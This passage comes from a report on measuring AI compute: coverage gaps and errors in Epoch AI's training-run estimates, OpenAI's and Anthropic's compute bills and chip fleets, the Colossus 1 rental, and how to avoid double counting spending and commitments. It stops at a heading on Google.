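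One missing large run can lower the total more than hundreds of missing small ones. The eight models without a compute figure on the mid-2025 list include OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the video generators Sora and Veo 3. The list's total is 2.7 times Grok-3's training compute without these eight models, and would rise to 2.9 times if each used 10^25 FLOP or 4.4 times if each used 10^26. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they used more.

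Some training runs don't appear in any list of models. Rahman and colleagues searched leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, and found 81 models with confirmed compute above 10^23 FLOP and 86 more that might exceed it. They warned that laboratories may also train large models without announcing them, and said they had no idea how many. They also couldn't tell whether some commercial products, such as Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, had their own large model or used OpenAI's.

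Some evidence now weighs against relying on Epoch AI's assumption that the largest models of any period would usually become public. Nesov points out in his reply to backslashN that the chart of Claude models Kaplan published in December 2026 includes unreleased ones. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute those unreleased models used. Others outside the five leading developers also have plenty of hardware for unlisted training, since those five together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute.

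Epoch AI's projection also leaves out fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. It counts only runs that start from scratch, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The main database lists the original model for 709 entries, but Epoch AI has a figure for fine-tuning compute for only 260. This omission was minor when fine-tuning used a small fraction of the original training compute. According to Epoch AI, training a model to reason step by step probably took less than a tenth of the original compute for an early version of o1, but the amount was growing about tenfold every three to five months. It could soon exceed the original compute, and a total that counts only original training runs would then miss over half of the compute used to train the final models.

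### Errors at the top

Even where a figure exists, it may be far off. Epoch AI labels an entry in its database "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. For several models on the mid-2025 list, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

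Random errors of this kind partly cancel when the estimates are added up, but they distort the ranking. They spread the estimates out, so the distribution looks steeper than it is, and the model ranked first is more likely to be there because its estimate is too high.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 shows how little one can infer from the top of the list. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 7 × 10^25. Using Nesov's figure instead reduces the sum of the list by only 6%, but it raises the exponent inferred from the two largest runs from 1.6 to 2.7 if Opus 4 stays in second place.

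Better data may be slow to arrive. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as accepting that its disclosure hurts the company competitively. Anthropic's upper limit on the training compute of most of its models that year helps correct a count of models above the threshold, but it can't establish any laboratory's place in a ranking.

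### When the largest run stops growing

The method depends on the largest training run being a good guide to all the smaller ones. That was at least plausible for most of the past decade. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, as in the median scenario, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026 and would be on course for nearly 10^28 in February 2027. But the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

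Larger runs may exist that nobody has disclosed, but developers also had reasons to spend their compute differently. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If a developer uses its extra chips for experiments, its spending can multiply while its largest run stays the same size, and no value of s will show the difference.

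The method still gives a rough estimate for 2025. With Grok 4 as the largest run, multipliers of 1.64 and 7.5 give totals of 8.2 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. At the earlier rental price of $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, the year's final training runs would have cost between $1.1 billion and $5.2 billion.

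## OpenAI: from training runs to a whole compute bill

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or about 7%, went to the final training runs of released models. Even a perfect list of such runs would therefore miss most of what a laboratory spends on compute. OpenAI is the best-documented case because journalists have obtained its accounts and because it is the only leading laboratory to have published its power capacity year by year.

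### The 2024 bill

The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two as $5 billion of R&D compute.

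| Use of compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, research and other training | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The middle row covers many kinds of work. Developers run experiments at several scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

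Most of the final-run figure comes from one model, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The geometric means of these ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. The remaining $100 million or so covers the final runs of everything else OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo.

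Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million for GPT-4.5, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion. Final runs would then be between 5% and 26% of R&D compute. Both extremes are unlikely, since all three inputs would have to be off in the same direction, and even the upper one leaves about three quarters of R&D compute for other work. The guess about amortisation matters less, since if "multiple years" meant three, the share of final runs would fall only from about 10% of R&D compute to 8%.

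The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but later evidence supports their figures. The journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified. In those accounts, OpenAI's total R&D expense for 2024 was $7.8 billion. Subtracting $5 billion for compute leaves $2.8 billion for staff and other costs.

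OpenAI's R&D compute bill was ten times the cost of its final training runs, a ratio far above the median of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used. Their ratio covers the work behind a single model, while OpenAI's bill also covers research for later models and projects that came to nothing. If the tenfold ratio held across the industry, the $1.1 billion to $5.2 billion estimated earlier for the final runs of 2025 would imply $11 billion to $52 billion of R&D compute. The low end of that range looks too low, because OpenAI alone spent about $8 billion.

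### Two Chinese laboratories

OpenAI in 2024 could have been a special case. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from each model's FLOP. They used the rental method, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

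| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Final runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, even though the companies differ hugely in size. The exact shares are much less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its R&D figure includes compute it bought from others but not hardware it owns.

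Denain and Wu give MiniMax's $141 million as spending for the full year to September 2025, but in a separate breakdown Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025. If the second figure is right, a full year's R&D compute was larger, and the share spent on final runs was smaller than 22.6%.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. All the shares are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run.

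The bigger difference is in the share of compute spending that goes to inference. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown, that share was 21% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and only 5% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. At OpenAI, it was already 26% in 2024.

### The 2025 accounts

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 2.4 times as much as in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Final training runs probably became an even smaller part of the total, because Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, the main release of 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

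The audited accounts give slightly different figures. They show that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, including $19.2 billion for R&D and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, the expense of serving customers. Zitron reports that $17.2 billion of the total went to Microsoft: $10.6 billion under R&D, $6.0 billion under cost of revenue and most of the rest under marketing.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft exceed its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, even though Microsoft was only the largest of its cloud suppliers. Either the payments cover more than compute or the reported bill is a little low. The "roughly even" split doesn't quite match the payments either. If the two large charges were entirely for compute, R&D accounted for 64% of them. OpenAI's inference on other clouds could bring the overall split closer to even, but "roughly even" may still understate R&D's share.

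OpenAI didn't pay all of these expenses in cash. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same accounts, lists Microsoft computing credits among the non-cash items. An estimate based on OpenAI's cash outflow would miss any compute it paid for with credits.

### From gigawatts to chips

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, gave the company's compute capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these as year-end figures for IT power and converts them into chips in two steps.

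The first step is to take the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, and multiply it by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips: the A100, Hopper (H100 and H200), and Blackwell (GB200 and GB300).

| Chip | Server power per chip | With other IT equipment | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
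| H100, H200 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |

A megawatt of GB200s thus has about 1.8 times the capacity of a megawatt of H100s, so the result depends on OpenAI's mix of chips, which it hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It also assumes that older chips stayed in use, because OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts.

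Without the A100s, this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025, which works out to 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full simulation also accounts for the A100s, which lower the total, and for a small chance that the 1,900 megawatts overstate OpenAI's IT power. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The median corresponds very roughly to 600,000 Hoppers and 400,000 Blackwells.

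By the same method, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 385,000 a year later. Its capacity grew 17-fold in two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

The most serious doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power or total power. If they refer to total power, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance, the overhead factor of 1.4 lowers the estimate to about 1.24 million H100e.

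Rounding has little effect on the 2025 figure but a large one on the 2023 figure, where "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. OpenAI describes the growth in power during 2024 as threefold, but with rounding it could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to look for more precise values, but the bar heights matched the rounded numbers.

### From dollars to chips

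The cloud bill offers another way to estimate the same fleet:

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

At $2 an hour, $16.3 billion pays for an average of about 930,000 H100e over 2025. The fleet more than quadrupled during the year, so comparing the bill with OpenAI's power capacity on 31 December requires the company's spending rate on that date.

If spending grows steadily at a continuous rate g, then

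year-end spending rate = the year's total × g ÷ (1 − e^(−g))

The rise from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion gives a g of ln(16.3 ÷ 6.8), or about 0.87. The year-end rate is then 1.5 times the year's total, or $24.4 billion a year.

| Price per H100e-hour | Average for 2025, from $16.3 billion | End of 2025, from $24.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 1.43 million | 2.14 million |
| $1.70 | 1.09 million | 1.64 million |
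| $2.00 | 0.93 million | 1.39 million |
| $2.50 | 0.74 million | 1.11 million |

Epoch AI samples prices and growth patterns from ranges and gets a median of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. Assuming steady growth, that median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour. An August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis implies $1.30 to $1.60 for new long-term contracts, but OpenAI was probably paying more for chips it had rented earlier.

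The two medians for the end of 2025 are 6% apart. For the end of 2024 they differ by about 30%, with 506,000 H100e estimated from the compute bill and about 385,000 from power. If spending grew steadily, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. For the smaller fleet, that would be $3 an hour per H100e, when H100s rented for a little over $2. Spending may instead have risen late in 2025, in which case the rate at the end of 2024 was lower. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it needs no assumption about how spending grew.

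The estimates for 2025 aren't fully independent, so their close match is slightly weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that agreed better with the estimate from spending. Under the other interpretation, the medians would have been about 1.2 million and 1.6 million, but the ranges would still have overlapped. The spending estimate therefore supports the IT power interpretation but doesn't prove it.

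Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million would be about 13% of the total. That share is large enough to count as meaningful, though Nvidia gave no percentage.

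### Models on Microsoft's own cloud

Even if the two methods agree, they may both miss some of the compute used to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs the models in its own products, such as Copilot, and sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Until 2026 OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services and didn't pay for the compute, so its cloud bill excludes those chips. Its power figures probably exclude them too.

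In May 2026 Epoch AI thought including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. By September it was treating 25% as a high estimate. Adding 25% to 1.74 million gives about 2.2 million H100e.

Whether to include these chips depends on the question. They belong in a count of the hardware that runs OpenAI's models but not in OpenAI's spending, and OpenAI can't move them to research when it wants to train something. A world total already includes them in Microsoft's fleet. Comparisons between laboratories are harder because Anthropic does pay for the compute when its partners serve its models.

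### The other four laboratories

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the four other developers with the most compute. The estimates all measure the compute a developer can use, whoever owns it.

| Laboratory | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 385,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
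| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta publishes how it divides its chips.

Epoch AI's estimate for Meta starts with the 2.31 million H100e of chips the company owned. It assumes that 74% were running and that 52% of those went to the laboratory, while the rest were used to select posts and advertisements. A small allowance for rented chips brings the total to about a million H100e. The 52% is the weak point, because Meta had said only that most of its 2025 capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes things other than AI, and industry analysts guessed that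 the split was about half and half. Epoch AI gives a range of 33% to 80% for the laboratory's share and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

Estimating SpaceXAI's compute took far less guesswork, because its parent company has published chip counts for its two Colossus data centres near Memphis. The two data centres had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The main uncertainties are whether some of the next 110,000 Blackwells were already running by then and how much compute the company rented elsewhere.

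### Spending in 2026 and after

In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity imply a similar bill. If that capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged 1.13 gigawatts, and the company paid about $14.5 billion per gigawatt for the year. Some analysts forecast 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make that year's average 3.2 to 3.6 gigawatts. At the 2025 price, that would cost $46 billion to $52 billion.

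That price is well above the $8.5 billion a year it costs to own and run a one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model. Some of the gap is the cloud companies' profit. The bill may also include storage and other services, and the model describes a newer site than many OpenAI was using.

OpenAI's compute spending in the first quarter was below the pace needed to reach $50 billion for the year. 龙玥 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese report on figures OpenAI gave its shareholders, put first-quarter cost of revenue at $3.5 billion and R&D at $8.6 billion. Those two categories include nearly all of OpenAI's compute, but also many of its salaries. Compute therefore cost less than about $12 billion that quarter, while the annual figure requires an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

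Costs then rose quickly. First-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion imply total costs of $15 billion. By the third quarter, costs had reached about $21 billion, based on revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half. OpenAI had earlier expected to burn $25 billion. These later figures don't separate out compute, but they make it more likely that OpenAI reached its $50 billion than that it fell far short.

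The company's longer-term plans have grown too. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in July. A company presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", which may be a broader category than the compute in the February target.

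If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, the $856 billion plan would leave an average of about $200 billion a year for the following four years. Much of that is already under contract. 龙玥 reports that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $665 billion in purchases from cloud companies, roughly 40 times what it spent on cloud compute that year.

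## Anthropic: a company that rents its compute

Anthropic rents nearly all the compute it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure but only $482 million on property and equipment. Both figures come from its prospectus, the disclosure a company must make before it sells shares to the public. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October, and a third revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 17 November. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, unlike those for 2023 to 2025, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

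### The bill by quarter

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $433 million in 2023, You reports. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $9.86 billion, an annual rate of about $39 billion, which is roughly 90 times the 2023 figure. The expense grew slightly more than fourfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI.

The quarterly figures for 2026 have to be calculated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of $8.945 billion for the first half. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the third-quarter expense was 77.4% above the second quarter's. The second-quarter expense was therefore about $5.56 billion, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter.

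| 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Expense as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.39 billion | $4.73 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter | $5.56 billion | $11.56 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | 58% |

Before the filing, estimators had to rely on press reports, which turned out to be quite accurate. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The first figure was 11% too low and the second 8% too high, so their sum was almost exactly right. But spending actually grew 64% rather than 100%, because small errors in opposite directions can badly distort a growth rate calculated from neighbouring quarters.

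The press figure for 2025 is harder to check. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would be about $7 billion. If the 2023 figure had grown fourfold a year, it would have reached a similar $6.9 billion in 2025. According to the filing, compute expense in 2025 was 160% of revenue, so either estimate implies revenue of a little over $4 billion.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending still goes to R&D. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was closer to evenly split between the two. Anthropic's split is an estimate, probably because the same rented chips can be used to train a model one day and answer users the next.

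### What a rental price contains

A cloud company has to recover the cost of its hardware, buildings, electricity, staff and financing. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, servers and networks account for about 73% of the yearly cost, and the building, land and utility works account for 18%. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by less than 8%.

Those two shares include the cost of financing, which isn't shown separately. If servers and networks last five years, paying off their $26 billion without interest takes $5.2 billion a year. The model's figure is $6.2 billion a year, and the extra $1 billion is the return to lenders and investors.

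The owner's price also has to cover the hours it can't sell. If a fifth of the hours go unsold, it has to charge 25% more for the rest. Long contracts are cheaper partly because the tenant takes over the risk that the machines will stand idle. Whatever the owner charges beyond all this is its margin.

That margin can become very large in a shortage. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A laboratory that needs more chips next month has to outbid other tenants for existing machines, because nobody can build a data centre in time at any price. The rent can then fall anywhere between the owner's cost and what the chips are worth to the tenant who values them most.

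The chips Anthropic rents are worth a lot to it. In its prospectus, the company says that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute available and acknowledges that it has underestimated its needs in the past. In the first half of 2026, it took in more than $5 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. That revenue would have covered three times the rent on those chips, but not the cost of its research as well.

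In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, just over half of the quarter's total. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the amended prospectus, this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The prospectus doesn't give the size of the difference. Anthropic's compute expense grew 77% in one quarter, but some of that growth came from the higher price, so an estimator who divided the expense by a constant price would overstate how much Anthropic's fleet had grown.

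### Colossus 1

The best-known of these rentals is Colossus 1, one of xAI's two data centres near Memphis. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year and up to $45 billion in all, and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

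SpaceX, which also develops AI, rented its Colossus 1 supercomputer to Anthropic, a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. The deal may have made sense because these problems made the machines less useful to SpaceX when they had become very valuable to Anthropic.

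Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. The price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour if Anthropic got only Colossus 1, and $3.10 if it got all the compute that Colossus 1 and 2 had at the end of 2025, about 554,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has grown since, so Anthropic may have more than that, but it would need about 860,000 H100e to bring the price down to $2. Its other compute seems to be much cheaper, at about $1.30 per H100e-hour, based on the first-quarter bill and Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. That comparison is rough, since much of the other compute consists of Google and Amazon chips and the fleet estimate could be off by about 40%.

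As in the hypothetical $100 sale, the same Colossus 1 machines appear in the accounts of the seller (Nvidia), the owner (xAI, now SpaceX) and the user (Anthropic).

If an installed H100 costs $36,000, the hardware for 300,000 H100e costs about $10.8 billion. If that price is 38% above the price of the bare chips, the chips alone cost about $7.8 billion. The building adds about $5 billion if building and hardware costs are in the same proportion as in Epoch AI's data centre model. Newer chips cost less per H100e, so the true figures may be lower.

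| Where Colossus 1 appears | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | about $7.8 billion | mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| xAI's capital expenditure | about $15.8 billion | mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| SpaceX's revenue | up to $15 billion a year | from 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute expense | up to $15 billion a year | from 2026 |
| Anthropic's commitments | up to $45 billion | signed in 2026 |

The last three rows include part of Colossus 2. Adding up the column, counting only one year of rent, gives almost $99 billion for a facility that cost about $16 billion. The mistake is obvious in the table, but it is easy to make when the figures come from five documents published in different years, only one of which uses the name Colossus.

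In the third quarter, SpaceX reported $5,028 million of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is nearly the same amount as Anthropic's short-term compute bill. Cape Fear Advisors point out that neither company's filing connects the two figures. If both figures describe the same contract, adding SpaceX's AI revenue to Anthropic's compute bill counts about $5 billion twice for that quarter.

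### The rule against double counting

To avoid this, an estimator has to choose one point in the chain and count every transaction there and none anywhere else. For new chips, that point is the chip companies' sales. For new hardware and buildings, it is the owners' capital expenditure. For the compute used during a year, it is the user:

cost of compute used in a year = rent paid by final users + yearly cost of the chips that owners use themselves

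A final user is a company that doesn't rent the compute out to anyone else. The first term includes Anthropic's payments for Colossus 1, so the second must leave out SpaceX's costs for the same site. The chips SpaceX keeps for its own Grok models belong in the second term.

Colossus 1 adds a great deal to compute bills in 2026, but nothing to worldwide hardware purchases that year if xAI had finished paying for it in 2025.

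One weakness of the formula is that its two terms use different prices. Rent includes the owner's margin, but the cost of an owner's own chips doesn't. On the assumptions above, Colossus 1 costs its owner about $3.5 billion a year, which is the amount the formula would have counted while xAI used it. If half of the $15 billion rent is for Colossus 1, the formula now counts the same chips at $7.5 billion. Many such rentals would make the world's compute appear to grow even if no chips were added.

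Counts by laboratory can also include the same chips twice. Crediting SpaceX with all the chips at its published sites, then estimating Anthropic's fleet from its compute bill, counts Colossus 1 under both companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. All three also rent compute to it, so a dollar that Google invests and Anthropic then spends on Google's cloud should be counted only once, as compute spending.

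### Promises for the next two decades

The press also reports figures much larger than Anthropic's yearly compute expense. The amendment of 2 November put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These commitments cover almost two decades, so they are about 30 times Anthropic's compute expense for 2026, which will be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a slightly higher total from an amendment of 10 November and shows when the spending is due.

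| Period | Committed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Adding a commitment to a year's spending mixes a stock of promised payments with a yearly flow of costs. In a running total, it also counts the same money twice, because the $70.7 billion now in commitments will become part of the expense for 2026 and 2027 as Anthropic receives the compute.

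Anthropic may never pay some of the money. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or premises, or comes with a right to cancel. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility.

Anthropic may pay SpaceX far less than the headline value of their contract. Later agreements raised that value to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, show that either side can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. If either side gives notice as early as possible, Anthropic will pay less than $25 billion from October 2026 until the agreements end. Adding the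 original $45 billion to the $120.5 billion would be a mistake, because the later agreements amended the original one.

Other commitments are much firmer. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It still pays only as the suppliers deliver. The cloud companies report the same contracts as a backlog of future revenue, so lists of commitments and backlogs also overlap. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

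Spending can also exceed commitments. Anthropic's commitments at the end of 2025 included none of the SpaceX rent, because the two companies didn't sign their first agreement until May 2026.

The published totals disagree partly because they include different contracts. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported $518 billion in September, from a draft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported up to $750 billion in October, of which as much as $150 billion was still under negotiation. A few days later, Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, from the first public filing. That range is $417 billion in deals that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that day, so Anthropic must have signed most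 of these deals afterwards.

An estimator can't get a better total by adding the filing's own categories either. At the end of June, minimum purchases were $265.6 billion and leases that hadn't begun were $321.4 billion. Later agreements added about $245 billion. Together these come to $832 billion, or as much as $982 billion with an estimate for future Google chips that the filing leaves out of its table. Global Data Center Hub warns that these measures overlap.

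### Between renting and owning

Anthropic has begun to move away from ordinary cloud contracts. Under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and has other companies run them in data centres dedicated to its use. The first of these opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the chip leases last five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest.

A cloud customer pays a single price per chip-hour that covers everything. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has a lease for the chips, another contract for the building, and in some places a 20-year power agreement under which it also pays for the fuel. Dividing only the chip lease by the number of chip-hours gives a figure that looks low next to a cloud price because it leaves out the electricity and the building.

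US accounting rules treat some long leases much like purchases on credit, so the tenant records depreciation and interest instead of rent. Interest is usually reported separately from operating expenses, so Anthropic's compute expense could understate what it pays for its chips. Any gap would grow as leases replace cloud contracts.

Ownership is even harder to assign. According to Parekh, Anthropic has committed more than $160 billion to TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design them and has them made. Google normally buys TPUs for its own fleet and rents them out, so they count toward its capital expenditure. A TPU that goes from Broadcom to a leasing company and then to Anthropic may not appear in the accounts of Google or any other hyperscaler. Before the prospectus came out, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted reports of a chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's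 balance sheet.

Anthropic's capital expenditure doesn't include such chips, and a sum of the hyperscalers' budgets may not either. They do appear in Broadcom's sales and in the accounts of whichever company holds the lease. An estimate based on who owns the chips therefore has to count the leasing companies as owners, while one based on sellers' figures needs no correction.

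## Google: a company that owns its fleet

Anthropic pays suppliers for compute, but Google owns most of the chips it uses. Many of them are TPUs, which Google designs itself, and it doesn't publish how many TPUs it has or what it pays for them. An estimator has to infer the purchase price from a supplier's accounts, choose how many years to spread it over, and decide how much of the fleet to count.

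### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

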